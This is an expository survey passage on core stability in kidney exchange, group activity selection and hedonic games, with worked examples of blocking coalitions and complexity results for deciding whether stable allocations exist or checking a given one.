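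### When hospitals cap the length of a cycle

In kidney exchange, an agent is a patient and a willing donor whose kidney the patient cannot use. Surgeons usually perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A cycle of k pairs needs 2k simultaneous operations, so many programmes limit the length of cycles. The limit applies both to the cycles in an allocation and to the cycles that can block it.

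If the size of exchanges is capped, a core stable allocation may not exist. Suppose three patients rank each other's donors the way Ana, Ben and Cleo rank each other. Without a cap, a three-way exchange gives everyone their first choice. If only two-way exchanges are possible, each allocation has a pair that blocks it, as in the roommates problem.

Checking a given allocation remains manageable. A hundred pairs can form 4,950 two-way cycles and 323,400 three-way cycles, few enough for a computer to try them all. For any fixed cap k, the number of cycles within the cap grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of pairs. A computer can also avoid listing them by finding a shortest cycle in the allocation's envy graph, which takes polynomial time whatever the cap. The allocation has a strong block within the cap exactly when that cycle has at most k agents. For weak blocks, a computer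 can take each strict arrow in turn and find the shortest path back from its head to its tail.

Deciding whether a core stable allocation exists depends sharply on the cap, even when nobody is indifferent:

| Longest cycle allowed | Does a core stable allocation exist? | Deciding whether one exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | not always | polynomial time, by Irving's roommates algorithm |
| 3 | not always | NP-complete |
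| no limit | always | nothing to decide |

The problem for three-way cycles remains hard even when restricted to three kinds of agent. Biró and McDermid's *Three-sided stable matchings with cyclic preferences and the kidney exchange problem* considers families of a man, a woman and a dog, in which men care only about women, women only about dogs, and dogs only about men. Deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-complete if agents may leave unacceptable partners off their lists.

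Mészáros-Karkus proved in *Hardness results for stable exchange problems* that the version with three-way exchanges is also NP-complete when only pairs can deviate, even though there are fewer blocks to rule out. Using only a few three-way cycles in the exchange doesn't seem to help much either. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm has a running time in which the power of n is independent of the number of these cycles.

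### Searching with integer programs

For capped markets, researchers have turned to integer programming, in which a general-purpose solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints and maximise some total. Klimentova, Biró and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Integer Programming models for the stable kidney exchange problem*, look for the stable exchange with the most transplants. Let y(i, k) be 1 if patient i receives donor k's kidney and 0 otherwise. For each permitted cycle c, let c(i) be the donor whose kidney patient i would get in c. Their stability condition then amounts to requiring, for every permitted cycle c,

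Σ y(i, k) ≥ 1, summed over each patient i in c and each donor k with k ≽ᵢ c(i).

If the sum were 0, every patient in c would get a worse kidney from the exchange than from c, or none, so c would block the exchange. When there are no ties, ruling out weak blocks requires at least one patient in each cycle outside the exchange to get a strictly better kidney from the exchange than from that cycle.

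When no stable exchange exists, or when one would mean giving up too many transplants, Klimentova and colleagues minimise the number of blocking cycles instead. The organiser chooses how many transplants to give up to reduce that number. The researchers knew of no real programme that used stability, since programmes typically aim for as many transplants as possible. But they expected stability to matter more as patients communicate directly and as compatible pairs join in the hope of a better donor.

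Without a cap, a solver doesn't need a separate constraint for every cycle. Both graph tests, and the definition of a competitive allocation, amount to asking whether each agent i can have a number pᵢ that meets certain conditions:

| An allocation x is … | if the numbers can satisfy … |
|---|---|
| core stable | pⱼ > pᵢ whenever i strictly prefers house j to x(i) |
| competitive | the condition for core stability, and the owner of x(i) has the same number as i |
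| strictly core stable | the condition for core stability, and pⱼ ≥ pᵢ whenever i likes house j exactly as much as x(i) |

Quint and Wako's integer programs had exponentially many constraints, one for each set of agents and each possible exchange among them. *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* replaces these programs with concise formulations for all three kinds of allocation.

An example from the same work shows that requiring stability can reduce the number of transplants. Six patients can all receive kidneys through two three-way exchanges, but patients 1 and 2 would both rather swap with each other, so they strongly block this plan. Core stable allocations allow at most five transplants, and the only strictly core stable allocation has three.

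When an exchange maximises the number of transplants, a patient can lose by bringing a better donor. Suppose the largest exchange is a three-way cycle in which patient 3 gets her favourite kidney. If her donor then becomes compatible with patient 4 as well, two separate swaps may serve four people instead of three, and patient 3 gets a kidney she likes less. The strictly core stable allocation never penalises a patient in this way when nobody is indifferent between kidneys and cycles can be any length, but it sometimes can when cycle length is capped at three or more. In simulations based on real kidney exchange pools, *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* found that core, competitive and strict core allocations were much better than the usual methods at avoiding this problem, even with capped cycles, and with little loss of efficiency.

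## Choosing group activities: a deviation as an activity and a group size

A group that wants to do something together needs only an activity and enough people, so it has less to decide than people who swap houses, who must settle who gets which house.

Darmann, Elkind and colleagues (2014) introduced this setting in *Group Activity Selection Problem* after some of them faced it while organising a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. In their example, the people at a workshop have a free afternoon and can go on a hike, take a bus trip or play table tennis, all at the same time. They care how many others join as well as which activity they do, so the organisers can't simply send everyone to their favourite. Bus passengers share a fixed cost, so many will go only if enough others do, while each extra table tennis player leaves less playing time for the rest. Organisers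 who ignore numbers may end up with two people on a bus or 48 in a tournament with one table. A minimum for the bus helps only partly, since senior academics may accept a bus with four or five others while students can't afford it with fewer than ten.

Darmann and colleagues therefore let each agent rank pairs (a, k), meaning "activity a with k participants", where k includes the agent. Agents also rank doing nothing, which the paper calls the void activity. With p activities and n agents, each agent ranks pn + 1 alternatives. For ten activities and a hundred people, that is 1,001 alternatives per person, compared with more than 10²⁹ possible groups that include that person.

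Each agent does at most one activity, and only one group can do each activity. Two identical buses therefore count as two activities that everyone likes equally. If all activities are copies of one kind and there are at least n of them, agents care only about group size, and the model becomes a hedonic game with anonymous preferences, as in the chess club example.

An assignment π gives each agent i an activity π(i), which may be the void activity (doing nothing). The set of agents who do activity a is πᵃ, and its size is |πᵃ|, so each of these agents has the alternative (a, |πᵃ|). The assignment is individually rational if no agent would rather do nothing.

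### Who has to agree

*Group Activity Selection* papers differ in which deviations they study, but the definition of a strong block that matters here comes from *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* (2017), by Igarashi, Bredereck, Peters and Elkind. A coalition S and an activity a strongly block π if

πᵃ ⊆ S, and every i in S strictly prefers (a, |S|) to what π gives i.

An assignment is core stable if it is individually rational and no coalition and activity strongly block it.

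The condition πᵃ ⊆ S requires the coalition to include everyone who already does the activity. Suppose five people are playing table tennis and three others want to play. The three cannot send the five away, so they must want to play in a group of eight. The five must want this too, because the newcomers would change the size of their group and the five can refuse to let them in. If nobody is playing, the condition holds automatically and any coalition may start a game.

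In a hedonic game, no such condition is necessary, because a coalition can form its own group without using anything that belongs to outsiders. The condition is also unnecessary here for an activity with n copies, because a coalition can always find a copy that no outsider is using.

As in other hedonic games, a group can deviate without the consent of the people it leaves behind. For example, half the passengers on a bus can leave even if the rest must then pay twice as much.

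Core stability differs from Nash stability because a single newcomer also needs the participants' consent. An assignment is Nash stable if it is individually rational and no agent would gain by joining another activity, whether or not its participants agree. Suppose one person wants to play the piano alone and another wants to play only as a duet. If the first plays alone, the second would join, and the first would then leave. Darmann and colleagues found that for any number of agents from two up, there are cases like this, with one activity and no Nash stable assignment. But the assignment in which the first person plays alone is core stable, because the second cannot join without her agreement.

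Darmann and colleagues describe how to reuse the definition of a block from hedonic games by adding, for each activity, an agent who is indifferent between all groups. They nevertheless define stability separately, because these extra agents never want to deviate. A strong block requires every member to gain, so no coalition could strongly block by taking up an activity. Allowing weak blocks would be too permissive, since an activity's agent could leave its current participants and join a new group while remaining indifferent.

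### Why strict rankings rule out a separate weak block

For a weak block, S must still include everyone who does a, but only one member needs to strictly gain, provided none loses. If no agent is indifferent between two alternatives, every weak block is also a strong one.

To see why, suppose S and a weakly block π, but some member j does not strictly gain. Since j does not lose either and has a strict ranking, j must already have the alternative (a, |S|), so j does a in π and |πᵃ| = |S|. S contains πᵃ and the two sets have the same size, so they are equal. Every member of S therefore keeps the same alternative, which contradicts the assumption that some member gains. Hence every member of a weakly blocking coalition strictly gains, and the core stable and strictly core stable assignments are the same.

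In a house swap, strict rankings were not enough for this, because a member could help others trade and keep the same house. When people choose group activities, a newcomer changes the group size for everyone in the group, so nobody can take part in a deviation and keep both the same activity and the same group size.

When there are ties, a group can block weakly without blocking strongly, as with the firm that was indifferent between two workers. Suppose Dora wants to play chess with someone, Emil wants to play cards with someone, and Finn likes either game equally as long as he has company. If Finn plays with one of them, he and the other weakly block. No assignment is therefore strictly core stable, although the two assignments that give Finn a partner are core stable.

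### The check, one activity and size at a time

To check an assignment, first ask whether anyone would rather do nothing. If not, take each activity a and each size s from |πᵃ| + 1 up to n, and do the following:

1. Collect the set W of all agents who strictly prefer (a, s) to what they have.
2. See whether W contains everyone who already does a.
3. See whether W has at least s members.
4. If both conditions hold, keep the current participants and add other members of W until there are exactly s people. They strongly block the assignment.

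If no activity and size pass, the assignment is core stable.

Sizes up to |πᵃ| need no check, because a coalition smaller than πᵃ cannot contain it, and the only one of the same size that does is πᵃ itself, whose members would gain nothing.

The last step works because preferences are anonymous. Suppose eight people would gain from a hike for six. Each would gain whoever the other five are, so any six of them can form a strongly blocking coalition as long as they include everyone already hiking. Conversely, every member of a strongly blocking coalition of size s belongs to W, so the steps cannot miss such a coalition.

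There are at most pn pairs of an activity and a size, and the check goes through n agents for each pair, so it takes on the order of pn² comparisons. For a hundred people and ten activities, this is at most 100,000, while the number of coalitions exceeds 10³⁰. A witness can be just an activity and a size, such as "the hike, with six people", because one pass through the agents is then enough to collect W and find the coalition.

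Woeginger describes the same idea for hedonic games with anonymous preferences, where the check goes through the possible sizes one by one. With ties, the check also works for weak blocks if W contains everyone who would not lose and at least one member of W strictly gains. Since s is larger than the number of current participants, the group always has room for such a member.

The steps no longer work if agents care who else takes part, because dropping a surplus member might make another member unwilling. It then matters which s people remain, and with additive preferences the check becomes coNP-complete. *Non-obvious Manipulability in the Additively Separable Group Activity Selection Problem* (Fomenko and Varricchio, 2026) studies how to assign agents who add a value for the activity to a value for every other participant, and who may misreport these values.

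### Groups that must know each other

*Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* adds a network of links between agents, such as friendships. A group can do an activity together only if it is connected, meaning that a chain of links within the group joins any two members. If Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Cleo, but Ana and Cleo are strangers, Ana and Cleo can go on a hike together only if Ben comes too. A blocking coalition must also be connected.

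The set W of people who would gain may now fall into several separate parts. A coalition must lie within one part, so it is no longer enough for W as a whole to have s members. If people already do the activity, they form a connected group, so when W contains them all, they lie in the same part, and that part must have at least s members. If nobody does the activity, it is enough for any one part to have at least s members.

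To form a coalition of exactly s people from a part, one can start with the current participants, or with any one person if there are none, and repeatedly add someone in the same part who has a link to a person already included. The group stays connected throughout, so one can stop as soon as it has s members. This is easier than trimming the part to s people, because removing the wrong person could disconnect the rest.

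Finding the parts may require looking at every link, and there can be about n²/2 links. The whole check therefore takes on the order of pn³ steps, and *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* gives this bound. For the hundred people with ten activities, this is about ten million steps, which a computer still finishes quickly.

### Three people and one canoe

A core stable assignment may not exist even with only three agents. *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* shows this with three agents on a path and five individually rational assignments, each of which some coalition strongly blocks. In an example of the same form, agent 2 knows agents 1 and 3, who do not know each other. The three have one canoe and can also go on one guided hike.

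| Agent | Acceptable alternatives, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | canoe for two, hike for three |
| 2 | hike for two, canoe for two, hike for three |
| 3 | hike for three, canoe alone, hike for two |

Each agent would rather do nothing than accept an alternative that is not on their list. This leaves only five individually rational assignments:

| Assignment | A strong block |
|---|---|
| nobody does anything | 1 and 2 take the canoe |
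| 1 and 2 take the canoe | 2 and 3 hike |
| 2 and 3 hike | 3 takes the canoe alone |
| 3 takes the canoe alone | all three hike |
| all three hike | 1 and 2 take the canoe |

When agent 3 has the canoe, the check finds the block by testing pairs of an activity and a group size. For the canoe with two people, W consists of agents 1 and 2, who would both gain. W is large enough, but this pair fails because W does not contain agent 3, who is already in the canoe and would not gain. Nobody would gain from the canoe with three people.

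Nobody is hiking, so a group that deviates to the hike has no current participants to include. Nobody would switch to a hike for one, and only agent 2 would switch to a hike for two, because agent 3 would rather stay in the canoe. All three agents prefer a hike for three to what they have, and they are connected through agent 2, so they form a strongly blocking coalition.

The instability here comes from the shortage of canoes, not from the network. Agents 1 and 3 have no two-person alternative in common, so a link between them would change nothing. With a second canoe, agents 1 and 2 could share one while agent 3 took the other, and this assignment would be core stable. Agent 2 would still prefer to hike with agent 3, but agent 3 would refuse. Agent 3 would prefer a hike for three, but the other two would refuse.

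*Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* proves that a core stable assignment always exists if every activity has at least n copies and the network has no cycles.

### When a stable assignment is guaranteed

With only one activity, a core stable assignment exists on any network. We can find one by starting with everyone doing nothing and letting strongly blocking coalitions deviate, one at a time, until none remains. Each new group must contain the previous one and be larger, so there can be at most n moves. With two activities this argument fails, because a group that grows in one activity can take people from the other. In the canoe example, the moves form a cycle.

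A core stable assignment also always exists if agents only approve or disapprove of each alternative, meaning that an agent likes all approved alternatives equally, prefers them to doing nothing, and prefers doing nothing to the rest. The procedure for finding one again starts with everyone idle. Each round picks an unused activity a and a size k such that at least k idle agents approve of (a, k), and assigns k of those agents to a. The procedure stops when no such activity remains, which takes at most p rounds.

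The result is core stable. People with an activity already have their best possible outcome, so only idle people might join a strong block, and they would have to start an unused activity. If enough of them had approved of one, the procedure would have continued. *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* notes that the problem remains easy under approval preferences on any network.

However, a core stable assignment may leave people idle unnecessarily. Suppose one person approves of playing table tennis either with a partner or alone against a folded-up table, while another approves only of playing with a partner. If the first plays alone, the second has nothing to do. Both would approve of playing together, but the first would not strictly gain, so the two only weakly block. Darmann and colleagues showed that it is computationally hard to find an individually rational assignment that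 gives as many people as possible something to do.

Stability is also easy to achieve under decreasing preferences, where each agent always prefers fewer participants in the same activity. Nobody already doing an activity would gain from letting others in, so a strong block can only start an unused activity. If a group would gain by starting one, any member would gain even more by doing it alone. Checking an assignment therefore only requires testing whether any agent would rather do an unused activity alone.

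This also gives a simple way to find a core stable assignment. The agents choose in turn, each taking their favourite unused activity, or doing nothing if they prefer that. Any activity still unused at the end was available to every agent, and none of them preferred it to what they chose. With three activities and a hundred people, this may leave 97 people idle, many of whom would join an activity if its only participant let them.

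Agents with decreasing preferences can also reach a Nash stable assignment, in which nobody wants to join another activity, even without needing its participants' consent. Idle agents take turns joining their favourite activity, given how many people it already has. If a newcomer makes another participant want to leave, that participant becomes idle and chooses again later. Each departure follows an arrival, so the number of people in an activity never falls from one round to the next. The procedure stops after at most pn² rounds.

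When rankings are strict, another way to guarantee stability is to let a coalition deviate only if nobody it leaves behind becomes worse off. Every permitted deviation then helps some people and harms nobody. A Pareto optimal assignment has no permitted deviations, because no rearrangement can help someone without harming someone else. At least one individually rational assignment is always Pareto optimal, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

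The check must also account for the people left behind. For each activity, it finds every number of willing people who could leave without the remaining participants objecting. These numbers may have gaps. For example, the remaining members of a chess club might accept losing two people but not one. The check then looks for a way to choose one number from each activity so that they add up to exactly the number of newcomers the coalition needs. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which can be hard when the numbers are huge, but here none exceeds n, so the check still takes polynomial time.

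### Six people who all want company

Under increasing preferences, each agent always prefers more participants in the same activity. A core stable assignment may still not exist, because an activity can depend on one person who would rather be in a different one. In the following example, six agents choose among activities a, b and c, and no assignment is core stable.

| Agent | First preference | Otherwise |
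|---|---|---|
| 1 | b with at least three people | a with any number |
| 2 | a with at least two people | nothing |
| 3 | c with at least three people | b with any number |
| 4 | b with at least two people | nothing |
| 5 | a with at least three people | c with any number |
| 6 | c with at least two people | nothing |

Within each entry, the agent prefers larger groups. Only agents 1, 2 and 5 ever accept activity a, only 1, 3 and 4 accept b, and only 3, 5 and 6 accept c. Each activity therefore has at most three agents in an individually rational assignment.

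Suppose some assignment is core stable. Then agent 1 must be doing something. If agent 1 were idle, only agents 2 and 5 could be doing a. Agent 5 would refuse because fewer than three people would be doing it, and agent 2 would then refuse to do it alone. Activity a would be empty, so agent 1 would block by starting it. For the same reason, agents 3 and 5 must be doing something.

If agent 1 does a, then agents 2 and 5 must do it too, or the three of them would block by doing it together. Activity c can then have at most two people, so agent 3 refuses it and does b instead. But then agents 1, 3 and 4 block by doing b together, because agent 1 prefers b with three people to a, and agents 3 and 4 get a larger group than they have.

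If agent 1 does b, then agents 3 and 4 must also do b, because agent 1 accepts b only in a group of three. Agent 5 cannot get three people for a without agent 1, so agent 5 does c, either alone or with agent 6. Agents 3, 5 and 6 then block with c, which agent 3 prefers to b. Since agent 1 accepts only a and b, there are no other cases.

This is the cycle of Ana, Ben and Cleo again, with groups of three instead of pairs. Agent 1 leaves a for b, agent 3 leaves b for c, and agent 5 leaves c for a. Agents 2, 4 and 6 are there to bring the groups up to three. Without agent 6, the cycle breaks, because agent 3 can no longer find three people for c. The assignment in which agents 1, 3 and 4 do b and agent 5 does c alone is then core stable.

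Deciding whether a core stable assignment exists is NP-complete even if all agents have increasing preferences. The proof uses many copies of this example to encode exact cover by 3-sets, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in that problem is to decide whether some triples from a given list together contain every element exactly once.

Each element gets its own copy of the six agents and their three activities, and each triple gets one more activity. Each copy also includes two companions for agent 6. These three would rather do the activity of a triple that contains their element, but only in a group of nine with the corresponding agents from the triple's other two elements.

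The other five agents in the copy have a stable arrangement exactly when agent 6 leaves for one of these activities. A core stable assignment must therefore send every agent 6 to the activity of some triple, and each triple in use must receive the agents of all three of its elements, so the triples in use form an exact cover. Conversely, an exact cover gives a core stable assignment. The two companions prevent further moves, because they and agent 6 rank their element's triples so that at least one of the three objects to any switch from one triple to another.

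### Few activities are enough to make existence hard

Because the check is fast, the existence problem is always in NP. For anonymous hedonic games, where there are as many copies of the activity as agents, Woeginger credits Ballester with a proof that the problem is NP-complete. That result does not settle whether existence is easy to decide when there are only a few activities, or when a simple network allows few groups.

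*Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* shows that neither restriction helps much. The problem is NP-complete if the network is a path, a star, or a collection of small separate pieces. In a star, one central agent is linked to everyone else and there are no other links, so every group of two or more must include the centre. With two activities, at most one person outside the centre's group can take part in an activity, yet the problem remains NP-complete. The size of the centre's group is easy to guess, but choosing its members is harder, because those left out may be able to offer the centre a group it prefers.

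The problem is NP-complete for four activities when there is no network, or equivalently when every two agents are linked. The paper left the cases of two and three activities open. A stable assignment can fail to exist with two activities, as the canoe and hike example shows.

| Setting | Does a core stable assignment exist? | Deciding whether one exists |
|---|---|---|
| one activity | always | nothing to decide |
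| agents only approve or disapprove | always | nothing to decide |
| decreasing preferences | always | nothing to decide |
| n copies of each activity, network without cycles | always | nothing to decide |
| increasing preferences | not always | NP-complete |
| two activities, star network | not always | NP-complete |
| four activities, no network | not always | NP-complete |

In every row, checking a given assignment takes polynomial time.

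### When two groups want to trade places

The definition of a strong block lets a coalition move to only one activity, so it excludes some changes that would benefit everyone involved. Suppose one person has the only canoe and another has the only bicycle. Each wants to be alone but would prefer what the other has. In a housing market, the two would strongly block by swapping. Here neither can take the other's activity, because the coalition would have to include its current user, who would not want to share. The assignment is therefore core stable, although both would gain from a swap.

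The argument that split a house swap into separate trading cycles does not split such a plan into single activities, because the canoe's user can move to the bicycle only if the bicycle's user moves to the canoe, and vice versa.

One could extend the check to rule out any rearrangement that makes everyone better off, but this test is coNP-complete under both increasing and decreasing preferences. It is hard even when everyone is idle, because a rearrangement then makes everyone better off exactly when it gives each person an acceptable activity.

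Exact cover by 3-sets shows why an assignment that gives everyone an activity can be hard to find. Each element becomes a person, and each triple becomes an activity that only its three members accept, and only if all three take part. A strong block is easy to find when everyone is idle, since the members of any triple can start their activity. But giving everyone an activity at once requires triples that together contain each person exactly once. The anonymous check avoids this problem because it involves finding only one group at a time, whether or not the people left over can form groups of their own.

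## Groups of friends and enemies: when checking becomes intractable

The check for group activities no longer works when people care who else is in their group, as they do in most hedonic games. Searching for a strongly blocking coalition then requires checking particular sets of people, which far outnumber the possible group sizes.

One short way to describe such preferences is for each agent i to give every other agent j a number vᵢ(j), which is positive if i wants j's company and negative if i would rather avoid it. Preferences are additive if agent i values a group S at

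uᵢ(S) = Σ vᵢ(j), summed over every j in S other than i.

Being alone is worth 0, and S ≻ᵢ T means that uᵢ(S) > uᵢ(T).

Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games*, give an example with six agents whose feelings are all mutual, so that vᵢ(j) = vⱼ(i):

| Value to each other | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 1 |
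| 4 | 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 5 and 1 |
| −33 | all other pairs |

No agent accepts a group containing someone it values at −33, since its positive values add up to at most 19. In the group {1, 2, 3}, agent 1 gets 6 + 4 = 10, agent 2 gets 11 and agent 3 gets 9. The agents in {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 1} also get 10, 11 and 9, in the order listed.

Any two of these groups share a member, so a partition can contain at most one of them. If it contains {3, 4, 5}, agent 1 can have at most 6, and {5, 6, 1} strongly blocks because agent 5 goes from 9 to 10 and agents 6 and 1 gain more. Similarly, {1, 2, 3} blocks any partition containing {5, 6, 1}, and {3, 4, 5} blocks any partition containing {1, 2, 3}. If a partition contains none of the three groups, nobody has more than 8, and {1, 2, 3} blocks it. So no partition is core stable, and agents 1, 3 and 5 are in the same position as Ana, Ben and Cleo.

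### A list of groups or a table of numbers

Ballester's check goes through lists of acceptable groups, so it is fast only relative to the length of those lists. A table of additive values for thirty agents has 870 numbers, but expressing the same information as lists may take hundreds of millions of entries per agent.

But a short description doesn't always make checking hard. Woeginger describes two other ways to rank groups from the same table of numbers, and both allow a fast check.

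Suppose agents judge a group by the member they like most and break ties in favor of the smaller group. For each size k, draw an arrow from i to j if i would prefer any group of at most k agents that includes j to its present group. Some coalition of at most k agents strongly blocks exactly when the arrows form a cycle of at most k agents. Checking for such a coalition is the same as searching for a short trading cycle, because each member needs only one attractive companion.

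If agents judge a group by the member they like least, checking single agents and pairs is enough. Any two members of a strongly blocking coalition also form a strongly blocking pair, because each likes the other at least as much as their least-liked companion in the coalition.

Neither shortcut works with additive preferences, because an agent may need several friends in the group before a move is worthwhile, and may accept someone they dislike for the sake of the others.

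### Avoiding enemies

Checking is hard even when the values agents assign to one another are very simple. In 2006 Dimitrov and colleagues proposed two kinds of preferences in which each agent sorts all the others into friends and enemies. Under one kind, enemy-oriented preferences, an agent prefers the group with fewer enemies and, if those numbers are equal, the group with more friends. These preferences are additive, with a value of 1 for a friend and −n for an enemy, where n is the number of agents, so no number of friends can make up for an enemy.

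Anyone with an enemy in their group would rather be alone. If no group in a partition contains an enemy, a coalition can strongly block the partition only if all its members are friends with each other. Such a coalition is called a clique, and Fortnow's 300 mutual friends on Facebook are an example. Everyone wants to be in as large a clique as possible.

Sung and Dimitrov used this to turn the problem of finding a clique into a stability check. Suppose we want to know whether some network contains k people who are all friends with each other, where k is at least 3. The construction, as Woeginger presents it, is short:

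1. Make every person in the network an agent.
2. Give each of them k − 2 new friends, who are also friends with one another but with nobody else. Each person and their new friends form a clique of k − 1.
3. Let π be the partition into these cliques.

If the network contains k mutual friends, they strongly block π, because each would have k − 1 friends in the new coalition instead of k − 2, and still no enemies.

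Now suppose the original network has no clique of k people. Any clique made up only of people from that network then has at most k − 1 members. A clique that includes one of the new agents also has at most k − 1 members, because it can't extend beyond that agent's group in π. Everyone is therefore already in a group of the largest possible size, so no coalition blocks π, even weakly.

So π is core stable exactly when the network has no clique of size k. A fast method for checking partitions would also quickly decide whether a network has a clique of a given size, which is NP-complete. Checking is therefore coNP-complete for both strong and weak blocks.

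The smallest example has k = 3. Agents 1, 2 and 3 are friends with each other, and the only other friendships are between 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. The partition is {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 6}, so everyone has one friend and no enemies. Agents 1, 2 and 3 would each have two friends if they left together, so the triangle strongly blocks the partition, and none of the other 62 coalitions does. If agents 1 and 3 are enemies instead, there is no triangle, and the same partition is strictly core stable.

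With six agents, the triangle is easy to see. The same construction for six mutual friends, with k = 6, has thirty agents in six groups of five. Of the more than a billion possible coalitions, exactly one strongly blocks this partition.

A core stable partition always exists under enemy-oriented preferences, because all members of a clique rank it by the same measure, its size. But finding one is NP-hard, because every core stable partition must contain one of the network's largest cliques. Otherwise, the members of such a clique would all gain by forming it.

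### When only two agents matter to the others

Checking can be hard because of a complicated network of friendships or because of the values agents assign to each other. *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* proves that checking is coNP-complete even if every nonzero value involves one of two central agents. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two parts with equal sums.

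Take the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. Each number becomes an agent, who is alone in the partition under test. The two central agents, x and y, each have a partner at present. All values are mutual:

| Pair | Value to each other |
|---|---|
| x and x's partner | 9 |
| y and y's partner | 3 |
| x and y | 6.1 |
| x and the agent for number a | a + 0.1 |
| y and the agent for number a | −a |

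Agent x can get more than 9 only in a group with y and some of the number agents, whose numbers must add up to at least 3. Agent y can get more than 3 in such a group only if the numbers add up to at most 3. The number agents always gain 0.1 from joining x and y. So {x, y, 3} strongly blocks the partition, with values of 9.2 for x, 3.1 for y and 0.1 for the agent for 3. With other numbers, a strongly blocking coalition exists exactly when some of them add up to half the total.

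This construction needs values that may be extremely large. If there are few central agents and the values are small, a fast check exists. But on more complicated networks, checking stays hard even if the values between agents who matter to each other are only 1 and −1.

The check is fast if the links between agents form a tree, whatever values the links carry. The method takes any agent as the root and works up from the ends of the branches. For each agent, it adds up the values that agent places on those directly below it, counting only those it values positively and who are willing to join. An agent is willing to join the one above if its own total, plus the value it places on the agent above, exceeds the value of its current coalition. Some coalition strongly blocks the partition exactly when at least one agent's total exceeds the value of its current coalition. A similar method works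 on networks that resemble trees, provided each agent has only a few links.

### Seeking friends

Under friend-oriented preferences, the other kind from Dimitrov and colleagues, an agent prefers the group with more friends or, if the numbers of friends are equal, the group with fewer enemies. A friend is worth n and an enemy −1. Friendship can now be one-sided, so we draw an arrow from i to j if i considers j a friend.

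Finding a stable partition is easy here. The strongly connected components of this network, in which every member can reach every other by following arrows, form a strictly core stable partition. To see why, take any coalition S and look at the components it draws members from. Arrows between different components can't form a cycle, so at least one of these components, C, has no arrows to the others. The members of C who join S therefore have no friends in S outside C. There are three possibilities:

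- S leaves out part of C. Since C is strongly connected, some member who joins S has a friend in the part left behind. That member loses a friend and gains none.
- S contains all of C and other agents too. The members of C keep the same friends but have more enemies.
- S is exactly C, and nothing changes for anyone.

S does not weakly block the partition in any of these cases. A standard algorithm finds the components in time proportional to the size of the network.

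But a game may have other core stable partitions. In an example from Woeginger, p and q are mutual friends, and so are r and s. p also likes r, and s also likes q. The arrows lead from p to r to s to q and back to p, so all four form one component. The partition {p, q}, {r, s} is core stable as well. In it, q and r are each alone with their only friend, so they can't do better and won't join a strong block. The other two, p and s, don't like each other, so they won't form one either.

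An organiser who prefers smaller groups might want to use a partition like this one, and would need to check whether it is stable. Woeginger asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm can check any given partition under friend-oriented preferences, and marked the question as "should be doable". A decade later, *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* (Chen, Csáji and colleagues, 2023) proved that the problem is coNP-complete for both strong and weak blocks. Unless P equals NP, checking an arbitrary partition is therefore much harder than finding a stable one.

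### Enough friends, but not too many people

Checking remains tractable when it only involves counting friends. Chen and colleagues give a fast test for a coalition in which every member has more friends than in their current group. The test starts with all the agents and repeatedly removes anyone who doesn't have more friends among those remaining than in their current group. When no one else can be removed, the remaining agents form a strongly blocking coalition. If nobody is left, no such coalition exists, because the procedure never removes a member of one.

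Other coalitions may still block the partition. Each has a member who keeps the same number of friends and gains only by having fewer enemies, so the coalition must be smaller than that member's current group. It is hard to find a coalition that is both large enough to provide everyone with friends and small enough to satisfy this member.

The hardness proof uses exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of choosing triples that together contain every element exactly once. The friendships are arranged so that a blocking coalition must include at least seven agents for every element, plus six for each triple it uses, and those triples must cover all the elements. One agent for each element has a single friend in its current group and can have at most one in the new coalition, which limits the coalition's size. With six elements, the coalition can have at most 54 members. At least 42 of these are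 agents for elements, which leaves room for at most two triples. Two triples can cover six elements only if they don't overlap, so a blocking coalition exists exactly when there is an exact cover.

Chen and colleagues suggest that this complexity may be a barrier against manipulation, since a group that wants to know whether it could gain by deviating faces a coNP-hard question. But the protection seems limited, because the removal test quickly finds any deviation that gives everybody more friends, and a group that happens upon any other deviation can confirm it at once.

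They also examined which restrictions make checking easier. In the following table, an agent's degree is its number of friendship links, in either direction.

| Restriction | Checking a partition |
|---|---|
| no cycles of friendship arrows | polynomial time |
| degree at most 2 | polynomial time |
| all friendships mutual, degree at most 4 | polynomial time |
| groups in the partition no larger than a fixed size | polynomial time |
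| removing one arrow would leave no cycles, and nobody has more than three friends | coNP-complete |
| links can be drawn on paper without crossing, degree at most 4 | coNP-complete |
| the same, with all friendships mutual and degree at most 8 | coNP-complete |

If the arrows form no cycle, any group of two or more includes someone who has no friends in it and would rather be alone. The only core stable partition is then the one in which everyone is alone, so checking is trivial, but adding one arrow can make it intractable.

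Small groups make checking easier because of the size argument above. Suppose a hundred agents are in groups of at most four. After the removal test, any remaining strong block has at most three members, and there are only 166,750 coalitions of that size or smaller. The number rises steeply with larger groups. Chen and colleagues show that a much better method is unlikely unless something else, such as the degree, is also limited.

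This argument fails if agents can also be neutral towards each other. Neutral members add to a coalition's size without counting as enemies, so an agent who gains by having fewer enemies may be in a very large coalition. With neutral agents, checking is coNP-complete even if no group in the partition has more than three members.

*Core Stability in Hedonic Games among Friends and Enemies* (2017) shows that neutral agents also affect whether stable partitions exist. Under enemy-oriented preferences, a core stable partition is no longer guaranteed. Under friend-oriented preferences, one always exists and is easy to find, but a strictly core stable partition may not exist. For example, suppose agents 1 and 3 are enemies who both like agent 2, and agent 2 is neutral towards both. If either agent 1 or agent 3 isn't alone with agent 2, that agent can form a weakly blocking pair with her, because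 she is indifferent to the change.

### Caring about friends' happiness

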